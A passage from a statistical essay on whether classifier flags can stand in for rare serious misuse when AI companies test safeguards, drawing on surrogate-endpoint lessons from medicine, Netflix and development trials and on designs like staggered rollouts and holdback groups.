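The methods so far all rest on assumptions about one trial and its logs that those data can't confirm. A company that had measured both flags and serious misuse in many past experiments could instead check whether the safeguards that cut flags most had also cut misuse most. It could then use that pattern to predict a new safeguard's effect on misuse from flags alone.

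### Association between users and between trials

A proxy's record in past experiments shows its trial-level association with the outcome, which is the relationship across experiments between the effect on the proxy and the effect on the outcome. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, distinguishes this from individual-level association, the relationship between the proxy and the outcome across people. The two associations can have opposite signs. For example, users who draw flags do more harm than users who don't, but a safeguard that explained its refusals in detail might teach attackers to rephrase their requests, reducing flags but increasing harm.

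The attraction of trial-level evidence is that hidden intent no longer biases it. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show this with a linear model. For a user in trial k,

S = a_k + x_k W + γU + η

Y = b_k + βS + d_k W + δU + ε

Here x_k is the safeguard's effect on flags, d_k is its bypass effect, and β is the effect on harm of the behavior that flags record. Because of hidden intent U, regressing harm on flags in the logs would not give β. In a randomized trial, however, the effect on harm is simply

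y_k = βx_k + d_k

If no safeguard has a bypass effect, plotting y_k against x_k gives a straight line with slope β. In the earlier hypothetical, a change removed flags without preventing harm, and the surrogate index showed a 22% fall. Across a record of similar trials, the slope would be zero.

The slope still equals β if bypass effects are unrelated, across trials, to the effects on flags. Multiplying it by a new safeguard's effect on flags then gives only the part of the benefit that passes through flags. If the strictest safeguards also lead the most attackers to disguise their requests, the slope combines the effect through flags with the bypass effect. It still predicts the total effect of another safeguard of the same kind, but not of a different kind.

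### Noise that both estimates share

Nobody observes x_k and y_k exactly. If one arm of a trial happens to contain more malicious users, it will tend to have both more flags and more harm, whatever the safeguard does. The estimated effects x̂ and ŷ therefore move together by chance. With n accounts in each arm,

Cov(x̂, ŷ) = Cov(x, y) + (2/n) × Cov(S, Y)

The first term on the right is the covariance of the true effects across trials, and the second comes from the covariance of flags and harm among users within an arm. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the second term's effect by randomly reshuffling who was in which arm of real experiments, so that every true effect is zero. A plot of the estimated effects on two metrics will still show a strong relationship if the metrics are correlated among users.

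In the invented example, a regression across such placebo trials would give 149 extra cases of harm per 100,000 extra flagged accounts, which is exactly the gap between flagged and unflagged accounts in the logs. A record of weak experiments can therefore reproduce the surrogate index, including its confounding, and still look like experimental evidence.

How much this matters depends on how widely past safeguards varied in their effect on the flag rate. In trials with 50,000 accounts per arm, chance alone gives the estimated effect a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, noise would account for 44% of the variance in the estimates. The regression slope would then be 65 cases per 100,000 flags even if preventing flags prevented no harm. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, noise would account for only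 2% of the variance.

Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the bias, but analysts can correct for it in several ways. They can estimate the second term from user-level data and subtract it. Bibaut and colleagues also use a jackknife, which pairs each user's outcome with an effect estimated from everyone else in the trial, so that no user's chance variation enters both sides. A simpler method is to split each trial's users at random, then estimate the effect on flags from one half and the effect on harm from the other.

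In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023) remove noise from the effects estimated in past experiments before they build a proxy, and they tailor the proxy to the noise in the new experiment. Sigerson and colleagues explain that a larger experiment can use a less sensitive proxy that is better aligned with the outcome. A company with a large trial might therefore count only severe flags, which are rarer, rather than all flags.

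Correcting for noise can make it harder to choose between proxies. Provenzano studied 69 candidate proxies for profit in 262 experiments on a consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm. Only about 10% of the variation in the estimated effects on profit reflected true effects. In simulations based on this archive, ranking a random pair of proxies by the uncorrected correlation gave the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for one full correction.

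Provenzano explains the loss with two candidate proxies whose true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so the gap between them is 0.8 before correction and 0.2 after it. The random error in each estimate hardly changes, so the corrected ranking needs sixteen times as many experiments to be equally reliable. The correction narrows the gap only if the proxies most closely related to the outcome among users also track it best across trials, as they tended to in that archive. An AI company that wants to know how much harm a safeguard prevents needs the size of the slope, not just a ranking, so it has to make the correction and accept the extra uncertainty.

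### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked an index against 1,098 test arms from 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The index used the first 14 days of a daily measurement to predict its average over 63 days. They trained the index either on data from the same users before the test or on another test in the same product area.

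The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms that would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit at 63 days. Launching based on the index would have included 65% of the arms with a significant benefit at 63 days and none that were significantly harmful at that point.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the arms had no significant effect at 63 days. A rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been in agreement for about 79% of arms. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms. If both shares are right, the two methods disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, so they agreed on at most 92.5%, which is below the reported 95%.

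The proxy also had two advantages that flags lack. The early data were part of the long-term average, as in the California job training study, and the same users supplied both, so the same chance differences between arms affected both the prediction and the benchmark. The consequences of an error also differ. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed launches by running about 53% more two-week tests, but an AI company that wrongly trusted a safeguard could not make up for the resulting harm by testing more safeguards.

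### Nine development trials

The record is worse when the proxies are further from the outcome. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index on nine randomized trials in development economics that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. For each trial, the researchers trained an index on the control group, used it to predict the long-term outcome in both groups, and compared the predicted effect with the effect the trial found.

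The study tested ten versions of the index, from a regression on one surrogate to machine-learning methods that select among many. All ten underestimated the effect on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The true effect averaged 0.105 standard deviations, so the index missed about half of it. The index's standard errors were on average 52% of those from the real outcomes, so its estimates were more precise but biased.

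Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the surrogates missed some routes from the treatment to the outcome, and that these routes mostly worked in the same direction as the ones they captured. For example, deworming might raise income through social skills as well as schooling. The second is that the index pulled its predictions for individuals towards the average. This explanation is weaker, because a correct index does this too and still gives the right difference between arms if surrogacy holds.

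They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a positive long-term effect. That would be risky for safeguards, because the routes the index misses may work in the opposite direction. If a change stops some attackers but leads others to work in ways the classifier can't detect, an index based on flags will overstate the benefit.

Predicting the outcome better also did not make the estimated effect more accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relationship with the bias. Simple treatments had an average absolute error of 0.059, compared with 0.107 for treatments with several components or with components that varied between people. With only 16 treatments, that difference could be due to chance.

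### A vaccine for a disease too rare for an efficacy trial

Medical regulators have had to rely on a proxy for a harm about as rare as the one in the example. Serogroup B meningococcal disease causes meningitis and sepsis, and affects 0.5 to 5 people per 100,000 each year, according to *Meningococcal B Vaccination (4CMenB) in Infants and Toddlers*. An efficacy trial of the vaccine 4CMenB was not feasible, so European regulators licensed it based on a laboratory test that measures whether antibodies in blood kill the bacterium. Earlier research on US Army recruits had shown that such antibodies protect people.

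*Meningococcal B Vaccines as a Paradigm of Safe and Effective Vaccines* describes how regulators asked the manufacturers to study effectiveness after approval. The UK began offering the vaccine to all infants in September 2015. *The Development of a Vaccine Against Meningococcus B Using Reverse Vaccinology* reports an early effectiveness estimate of 82.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24.1% to 95.2%.

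After three years, cases in England had fallen by 75% in the age groups eligible for full vaccination. Yet Public Health England estimated that three doses were only 59.1% effective, with an interval from −31.1% to 87.2%. It compared the share of patients who had been vaccinated with the share of all eligible children who had. Because almost 88% of children had received the third dose, there were few unvaccinated patients to compare with. *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020), a set of US recommendations, cites a Canadian estimate of 79% with an even wider interval, from −231% to 99%.

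Argante, Abbing-Karahagopian and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the English data in *A re-assessment of 4CMenB vaccine effectiveness against serogroup B invasive meningococcal disease*. They noticed that the effectiveness estimate of 59.1% was hard to reconcile with the 75% fall in cases, which included unvaccinated children. Unless the vaccine also protected people who hadn't received it, its effectiveness in vaccinated children should have been at least 75%. Their model added cases from people outside the program and from the years before it, to show how case numbers were changing independently of the vaccine. It estimated that three doses were 80.1% effective, with an interval from 70.3% to 86.7%.

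The model assumes that, without the vaccine, the disease would have risen or fallen by the same proportion in every age group. All of the model's authors worked for GSK, the vaccine's manufacturer. But *Real-world effectiveness and impact of the 4CMenB vaccine*, which pools studies from five countries, finds almost the same effectiveness, 79.7%.

The antibody test therefore led regulators to the right decision. But antibodies have an advantage over flags because they kill the bacterium and so help cause the protection, whereas a flag only records a conversation. One successful vaccine is also only one check of the proxy, and that check required a national rollout, a register of confirmed cases and a comparison with people outside the program. A company could run a similar check by introducing a safeguard in stages, in random order, and comparing cases among accounts that have it with cases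 among accounts still waiting for it.

### How many trials a record of serious misuse would need

Each past trial contains very little information about serious misuse. With 50,000 accounts per arm, its estimate of the effect on harm has a standard error of about 4 per 100,000, while the effect in the example is about 0.9. Averaging K trials divides the standard error by √K. For 80% power, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

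K = (2.8 × 4 / 0.9)² ≈ 155

The company would therefore need around 150 trials just to show that safeguards with an average effect of this size reduce harm. Together, the trials would have 7.5 million accounts in each arm, about as many as the single large trial that the company couldn't run. Pooling trials lets the company reuse accounts over time but doesn't reduce the total data needed.

Validating flags takes more than this, because the company has to show that safeguards that reduce flags more also tend to reduce harm more. If the true slope is 149 cases per 100,000 flags and the safeguards' effects on the flag rate have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, detecting the slope would take about 630 trials.

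Sigerson and colleagues report that online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so 630 experiments is not a large number in itself. But few of those experiments would test safeguards, and a company would have to investigate serious misuse equally thoroughly in every arm. The archive would also be selective, because platforms tend to stop experiments early when the results are clearly bad. This leaves less evidence about how a proxy behaves when a change does damage.

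### Validating on a more common harm

The usual remedy is to validate flags against a less severe harm that occurs more often. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the harm's frequency. For confirmed fraud at 400 cases per 100,000 accounts, a hundred times the rate of serious misuse, two trials would be enough to detect an average fall of 22.5%, and about six could detect the slope if the fall in fraud grew in proportion to the fall in flags.

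This approach assumes that a given fall in flags goes with the same proportional fall in both harms. The meningococcal vaccine shows how that can fail. Many people carry the bacterium in their throats without becoming ill, so carriage is milder and far more common than the disease. *Preventing invasive meningococcal disease in early infancy* notes that the vaccine has reduced disease but that researchers have not demonstrated a corresponding effect on carriage. Anyone who judged the vaccine by its effect on carriage would probably have rejected it.

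For safeguards, the reverse error is more worrying. A change might deter casual fraudsters, who give up after one refusal, but not a patient group trying to break into a hospital's network. Flags would then track fraud well and serious misuse badly. The company can look for signs of this by testing flags against several harms of increasing severity. If the slope, relative to each harm's overall rate, shrinks as the harms become more serious, the company has reason to expect that a drop in flags will predict an even smaller proportional drop in the most serious harms. If the slope stays constant, the company still has to extrapolate to harms too rare to test.

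### Experiments on simulated users

A company could also try to create the missing experiments by using language models to simulate users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when such experiments can reveal an effect on people. They treat the model's response as a surrogate for the human response. An analyst learns from human data how the two responses are related, then applies that relationship to an experiment on simulated users. The method requires surrogacy and comparability, with the simulated response replacing flags and the human response replacing harm.

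Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 headline tests from the news site Upworthy, in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers averaged ten answers per headline from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to reduce random variation. The averaged answers predicted a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Calibrating them to human data raised the predicted fall to between 0.056 and 0.079 points, depending on the calibration method. Even the largest of these is only about two thirds of the human effect, although the remaining gap could be due to chance.

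Newer models may predict people's behavior better, but calibrating them would still need human outcomes, which the company lacks for serious misuse, though they are plentiful for clicks. Persson and colleagues also propose a test that uses past treatments and can reject surrogacy, but they warn that passing it doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment. They recommend a pilot on real people, which is more useful when the treatment is novel and a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Both conditions apply to a new safeguard against serious misuse, but a small pilot would contain almost no cases of it.

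Simulated users are more useful for finding ways flags could mislead. A company can make every simulated user an attacker, so that harm is no longer rare, and record both the flags and whether each attacker completes a dangerous task in a sealed test environment. It could compare dozens of safeguards in a few thousand runs. If a safeguard halves the flags but simulated attackers succeed as often as before, the company has found a possible failure of surrogacy and can search its logs for the tactics those attackers used. It can't infer from the simulations how many real attackers would use those tactics, so it can more easily find evidence against a proxy this way than validate it.

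### Why a record may not carry over

Predicting from past trials assumes that the new safeguard resembles the old ones. Suppose a company established its slope of 149 cases per 100,000 flags from many trials of refusal training, and now tests an identity check at sign-up. In the earlier hypothetical case, 2,000 of every 100,000 accounts were flagged. People with serious intent owned 30 of those flagged accounts and committed all 4 cases of serious misuse.

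If the check keeps out half of these people, it prevents 2 cases but removes only 15 flagged accounts. The slope from refusal training, which reduces flags across all kinds of users, would predict a fall of 0.02 cases, about one-ninetieth of the actual fall.

Sigerson and colleagues report that short-term benefits on platforms rarely turn into long-term damage, but changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook once weakened the parts of its ranking system that demoted clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Anyone predicting the long-term effect from a record of ordinary product changes would have been wrong about this change, which is closer to a safeguard than most of what platforms test.

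A record can also become outdated, even for one kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where engagement at 7 days has predicted engagement at 60 days. If a team then sends users a notification every seventh day, the notifications raise 7-day engagement without creating the lasting interest that used to accompany it. Similarly, once a company rewards its engineers for reducing flags, they may find changes that reduce flags in ways no earlier safeguard did.

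The company can guard against this by grouping past trials by how their safeguards work and using only the trials whose safeguards resemble the new one. But it then needs 150 trials in each group to show an average effect on serious misuse, and several times as many to validate flags as a measure of that misuse.

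## Fifth answer: do not let a proxy replace the harm

A company that distrusts proxies can count serious misuse itself, in a randomized comparison large and long enough to contain cases. Flags may still help with the calculation, but they never replace the outcome. This is the slowest and most expensive of the five answers. The best argument for it comes from medicine, where doctors who trusted a proxy prescribed drugs because of it that raised their patients' risk of death.

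### The heart-drug trial

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death. For this reason, more than 250,000 US patients a year took encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular beats (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats also prevented deaths. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The trial gave encainide to 432 patients and its matching placebo to 425, and flecainide to 323 patients and its matching placebo to 318. The table shows the deaths after an average of ten months.

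| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The investigators had already stopped giving both drugs because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but by these counts it was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, a factor of 2.4.

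Irregular beats predicted death, and the drugs could suppress them in every patient enrolled, so the drugs would have looked completely successful in a trial that measured only irregular beats. But 27 of the 37 extra deaths came from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were meant to control.

### How surrogates fail

Fleming and Powers build on earlier work by Fleming and DeMets, who coined the warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." They describe four ways a treatment can improve a proxy but not the outcome, or the outcome but not the proxy.

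One way a proxy can mislead is that it shares a cause with the outcome but does not influence it. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 immune cells. Raising the CD4 count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the count and the risk. Hidden intent can likewise cause both flags and serious misuse.

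A disease may also develop through several causal pathways, with the proxy on only one of them. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the one that produced a stronger response on two leading antibody measures prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. A proxy can also miss a real benefit. In children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, the drug interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% without detectably improving the ability of their cells to kill bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered using that ability as the trial's main outcome, which would have led them to reject a drug that worked.

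Even a proxy on the main route to the harm can mislead if nobody knows how large or lasting a change is needed. In one trial, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored full blood flow within 90 minutes in 60% of heart attack patients, compared with 45% for the older drug alteplase. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, slightly more died on reteplase than on alteplase, 7.43% against 7.22%. Researchers then reexamined the first trial and found that reteplase had restored full flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes, 27% against 39%. Similarly, a company that counts flags for two weeks may miss attackers who need a month to find a way around a new safeguard.

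Lastly, the treatment may affect the outcome in ways unrelated to the proxy, which for a safeguard is a bypass effect. Fleming and Powers consider this the likely explanation for the heart drugs.

Fleming and Powers do accept some surrogates as validated, including blood pressure for several classes of blood pressure drugs. They put antibody levels in HIV vaccine trials at the lowest of their four levels of evidence, which is for measures of biological activity that nobody has shown to predict a benefit to patients. On the data in the invented example, flags belong at that level too, because they are strongly associated with serious misuse but the company has never seen a safeguard reduce both.

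### The surrogate paradox

The heart drugs are the standard example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses them to introduce it. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A safeguard could do this even if the classifier catches all misuse. Suppose 400 of every million accounts belong to people with serious intent. The safeguard makes refusals firmer, which discourages curious users. People with serious intent keep trying, so the classifier flags them more often, and some of them learn from the attempts. The chance that a person with serious intent commits serious misuse rises from one in ten to one in eight.

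| Per million accounts | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts, ordinary users | 19,700 | 13,640 |
| Flagged accounts, users with serious intent | 300 | 360 |
| All flagged accounts | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Harm cases among flagged accounts | 30 | 45 |
| Harm cases among unflagged accounts | 10 | 5 |
| All harm cases | 40 | 50 |

Harm rises by 25%, even though flags fall by 30%, exactly as in the company's trial, and the surrogate index again predicts a 22% fall in harm. Flags also become a better guide to which accounts are dangerous. Flagged accounts do about 150 times as much harm per account as unflagged ones without the change, and more than 600 times as much with it. An engineer who checked only whether the classifier still picked out dangerous accounts would therefore miss the rise in harm.

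The paradox can't occur with a single yes-or-no flag if surrogacy holds. The effect on harm would then equal the change in the flag rate multiplied by the difference in harm rates between flagged and unflagged accounts, so fewer flags would always mean less harm. In the table, surrogacy fails because the harm rate among flagged accounts rises from 150 to 321 per 100,000.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can test on observed data. An AI company would struggle to use any test that involved the harm, because its trial would have so few cases.

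### What the data allow when surrogacy fails

A company can ask how bad things could be if it gave up surrogacy but kept comparability. Athey and colleagues derive the exact range of effects that remains possible for a yes-or-no outcome. Without account traits, the surrogate index μ(s) is the harm rate in the logs at flag status s, and the surrogate score ρ(s) is the share of such trial accounts that have the change. Comparability then implies

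μ(s) = ρ(s) × μ_E(s, 1) + [1 − ρ(s)] × μ_E(s, 0)

The left side is known. On the right, the harm rates in the trial with the change, μ_E(s, 1), and without it, μ_E(s, 0), could be any two numbers between 0 and 1 that average correctly. The gap between them is largest when one of them is zero:

−μ(s) / [1 − ρ(s)] ≤ μ_E(s, 1) − μ_E(s, 0) ≤ μ(s) / ρ(s)

The limits are sometimes tighter because no rate can exceed 1, but not with the example's numbers. Putting these limits into the formula for the error when surrogacy fails gives the range for the effect.

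In the example, a shortcut is to bound the effect using the expected total number of cases. The index predicts 3.98 cases per 100,000 in one arm and 3.09 in the other, so the whole trial of 100,000 accounts should contain about 3.5 cases. Comparability fixes this total but not how the cases are split between the arms. If they all fell in one arm of 50,000 accounts, the rate would be 7.1 per 100,000 in that arm and zero in the other. The effect therefore lies between −7.1 and +7.1 per 100,000.

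This range is narrow in absolute terms, because a harm that affects 4 accounts in 100,000 can't change by much more than that. But we can't tell from it whether the change helps. With two equal arms, the range is symmetrical around zero even if flags fall by 90%, because the few accounts still flagged under the change could be responsible for all the harm expected from flagged accounts. The range would show the direction of the effect only if the change removed practically every flag. Across 10 million accounts, the range runs from 707 cases prevented to 707 cases caused, while the logs contain only 392 cases in total.

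If the company gives up comparability but keeps surrogacy, the range is much wider but the problem is less serious. The effect is then the 0.6-point fall in the flag rate multiplied by the unknown gap in harm between flagged and unflagged accounts. That gap could in principle be anything from −1 to 1, so the effect could be anything from −600 to +600 per 100,000. But if the company accepts that flagged accounts are even slightly more dangerous than unflagged ones, it knows that the change reduces harm. No similarly mild assumption settles the direction of the effect when surrogacy fails.

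Worst cases are usually too pessimistic, so Athey and colleagues also provide a version for sensitivity analysis, which asks how large a violation would overturn the result. Suppose that, among trial accounts with the same flag status, harm with and without the change differs by at most c. The effect then lies within

estimate ± c × E[ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / (ρ(1 − ρ)) | E]

where ρ is the share of all trial accounts that have the change. In the example, the last factor is 0.999, so the range is simply −0.89 ± c. An average bypass effect of 0.9 cases per 100,000 in the harmful direction would cancel the estimated benefit. Allowing for chance error too, a bypass effect of 0.63 would be enough to bring the confidence interval to zero.

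Whether 0.9 is large depends on how many people have serious intent. If they hold 40 of every 100,000 accounts, 0.9 means that the change leads about one in 45 of them to commit misuse they otherwise would not have committed, which is easy to imagine. The value of c must also be large enough to allow for gaps that hidden intent produces without any bypass effect. In the earlier hypothetical case, where a change removed flags but prevented no harm, the gap among unflagged accounts was also 0.9.

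If a company could defend a limit of 0.4, a tenth of the harm rate, it would conclude that the change prevents between 12% and 32% of serious misuse, before allowing for chance. The trial and logs can't supply that limit, so it would have to come from another source, such as investigators who know how attackers have responded to past safeguards.

### Counting the harm itself

If the direction of the effect depends on an assumption that the company can't check, the company can try to observe the effect directly. An ordinary trial would need 7 million accounts per arm. Two methods can get around this obstacle, and both rely on the fact that a company eventually gives most safeguards to everyone.

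In a staggered rollout, every account gets the change, but at a randomly assigned time. In the example, 8 million accounts don't yet have it. Suppose the company randomly divides them into four waves of 2 million and gives the change to one more wave at the start of each period, with each period as long as the one used to measure the example's rates. In the first period, 2 million accounts have the change and 6 million are waiting. In the second, 4 million have it and 4 million are waiting, and in the third, 6 million have it and 2 million are waiting. The analyst compares the two groups within each period, so that a general rise or fall in attacks doesn't distort the result, and then pools the three comparisons.

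These accounts had 3.6 cases per 100,000 in the logs. If the change prevents 22.5% of cases, there would be about 770 over the three periods, and the company would have an 89% chance of detecting the effect. The company could still give risky accounts a higher chance of getting the change early, as long as it records those chances and the analyst corrects for them. It must not let staff move particular accounts forward without a record.

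The other design is a holdback group, a random set of accounts that go without the change long after everyone else has it. Let m₀ be the expected number of cases in the holdback group and m₁ the number among accounts with the change. For 80% power to detect a 22.5% fall, the two numbers must satisfy

1/m₀ + 1/m₁ ≤ 1/121

The table applies this to the 8 million accounts. The last column shows how many cases the company would have prevented by giving the holdback group the change from the start.

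| Share held back | Accounts held back | Periods needed | Preventable cases in the holdback group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000,000 | 1.9 | 62 |
| 25% | 2,000,000 | 2.4 | 39 |
| 10% | 800,000 | 4.8 | 31 |
| 5% | 400,000 | 9.0 | 29 |

A smaller holdback group takes longer but results in fewer cases. But even if the number of cases with the change were unlimited, any design based on a simple comparison of cases would need at least 121 cases in the holdback group to detect an effect of this size. The change would have prevented 27 of those.

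A long holdback also has practical problems. The company will probably replace its model or add other safeguards before nine periods have passed, and the comparison would then mix several versions of the change. Attackers may also discover that some accounts are less protected and move their work there. Cases would then rise in the holdback group and fall elsewhere, making the change look more effective than it is. Keeping each organization or set of linked accounts in one group would reduce this problem but not remove it.

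### A trial in which prevention was followed by more harm

Health researchers have used this approach for self-harm. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a trial in US health systems. Each week, a computer program searched medical records for outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-injury on a routine depression questionnaire, and randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

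The researchers offered the first group care management, in which a clinician regularly assessed their risk by online message and helped arrange follow-up care. They offered the second group online training in four skills from dialectical behavior therapy, an established treatment for people at risk of suicide, with a coach who sent reminders. The third group continued with usual care, and the researchers never contacted them. The researchers measured outcomes from medical records, insurance claims and death certificates instead of interviewing patients. They compared the groups as originally assigned, whether or not patients accepted the offer.

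*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports results for 18,644 patients over 18 months. The hazard ratio compares the rate of self-harm in each intervention group with the rate under usual care.

| | Patients | Patients who harmed themselves | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
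| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Care management made no clear difference, and patients offered skills training had a 29% higher rate of self-harm. The evidence that skills training did harm is not overwhelming, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. For severe self-harm, meaning cases that led to hospitalization or death, the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.91, which includes no effect. But the trial provides no evidence of the 25% reduction that health system leaders had said they would need to see before adopting such a program.

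The reasoning behind the skills training resembled the case for a surrogate. Earlier research had suggested that the full, in-person therapy works partly by teaching these skills, so the designers expected a program that taught them to reduce self-harm. If the researchers had measured only participation, they would have found that 39% of patients took part in skills training, compared with 31% in care management, and might have favored the program with the worse outcome. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk."

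About 6,200 patients per group were enough because the trial enrolled only people at high risk. More than 3% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, about 800 times the rate of serious misuse in the example. A company could similarly limit its trial to accounts flagged before it began. If those accounts did harm at the same rate as currently flagged accounts, 150 per 100,000, each arm would need about 185,000 of them. The company has 196,000 in total, so a trial that used them all would take about two periods. The result would apply only to accounts with earlier flags, and a quarter of the cases in the logs come from unflagged accounts.

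### Withholding a safeguard

One objection to a holdback group is that it leaves some accounts without a change the company has some reason to think will help. Simon and colleagues faced a similar objection when ethics boards questioned whether researchers could assign suicidal patients to usual care. They answered that these patients would receive exactly the treatment they would have received without the study.

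This argument is weaker for an AI company. The outreach programs did not exist outside the trial, whereas a company can often switch on a finished safeguard for everyone, so some accounts would lack it only because of the study. The risk also falls on different people. In the self-harm trial, the participants bore it and could refuse the programs. If someone uses an account in a holdback group to attack a hospital, the victims are patients who never used the model and can't consent to the risk.

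But the company doesn't know that the change works. More than 250,000 people a year took the heart drugs because doctors thought the benefit was obvious, and comparison with a placebo group revealed the danger. Giving everyone a harmful safeguard would also create victims who did not consent, and without a comparison group nobody would discover the harm. A staggered rollout is easiest to justify when the company would have introduced the change gradually anyway, to catch technical faults. Choosing the order at random then has little downside beyond losing the chance to protect the riskiest accounts first. If the company could have covered all 8 million accounts on the first day, the three-period rollout described above would allow about 97 preventable cases.

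A holdback makes sense only for harms that people could tolerate seeing a hundred times. Allowing 27 preventable cases of account takeover or fraud may be acceptable if the answer will shape safeguards for years. If the harm is an attack that could kill thousands of people, a holdback is plainly unacceptable, and the company should give everyone the safeguard and accept that it will never have a direct count of the effect.

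Checking the results during the trial limits the damage. Simon and colleagues planned to check for increased self-harm three times a year. They did not try to judge whether the study had caused any individual suicide attempt, because that would require comparing rates. Judging whether a safeguard caused a single attack by a user would require the same comparison. Large harmful effects also appear quickly. If a safeguard multiplied serious misuse by 2.4, as the heart drugs multiplied deaths, the first wave of 2 million accounts would produce about 170 cases in one period instead of the expected 72.

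Simon and colleagues planned no early checks for benefit, partly because stopping the trial would only have returned everyone to usual care. A company, however, can immediately give a safeguard to the accounts still waiting if early results show that it works. The company should therefore check for benefit too, using statistical methods that account for repeated looks at the data.

### Using flags only for precision

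There is a compromise in which the company counts the harm but uses flags to make the count more precise. Kallus and Mao worked out how much this can achieve without assuming surrogacy, and Liu and colleagues use their estimator as a benchmark. It is useful when the outcome is missing for some participants. Let R = 1 if the company has investigated an account thoroughly enough to know whether it committed serious misuse, and R = 0 if it hasn't. Leaving out traits, the harm rate in arm w of a randomized trial is the average, over all accounts in that arm, of

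m̂_w(S) + [R / r̂_w(S)] × [Y − m̂_w(S)]

Here m̂_w(S) is the predicted harm rate for accounts in that arm with flag status S, and r̂_w(S) is the share of them that the company investigated. The first term predicts the harm for every account. The second uses the investigated accounts to correct the prediction, giving each one extra weight to represent similar accounts that nobody investigated. Each arm has its own predictions, so the method allows flagged accounts to be more or less dangerous under the change than without it. The method assumes that, among accounts with the same flag status in the same arm, the company's choice of which to investigate is unrelated to the harm. Randomly choosing some accounts to investigate would ensure this.

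If the company has investigated every account, R and r̂ both equal 1 and the predictions cancel, leaving the plain average of Y, so flags recorded during the trial do not affect the estimate. Kallus and Mao proved that no estimator can do better in large samples unless it makes a further assumption such as surrogacy.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of HIV drugs in 2,139 adults. The outcome was the CD4 count after 96 weeks, which was missing for 37% of patients, and the proxy was the count after 20 weeks.

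| Use of the 20-week count | Estimated effect, cells per mm³ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 62.0 | 9.6 |
| Used only for precision | 62.1 | 9.2 |
| Used as a surrogate | 31.5 | 3.9 |

Using the early count for precision left the estimate almost unchanged and reduced the standard error by 4%, about as much as enrolling 9% more patients would. Assuming surrogacy reduced the standard error by more than half but also halved the estimated effect. Among patients with similar early counts and backgrounds, those on the newer treatments still had later counts about 37 cells higher, so the surrogacy assumption almost certainly failed.

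The gain would be far smaller for serious misuse. Flags explain only about 0.1% of the variance in harm, so using them in this way would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 0.05% if the company investigated a random half of its trial accounts. Flags from before the trial could serve as covariates even when every account is investigated, but they too could remove only about as much variance as they explain. With only two cases expected per arm, no adjustment could make the estimate precise.

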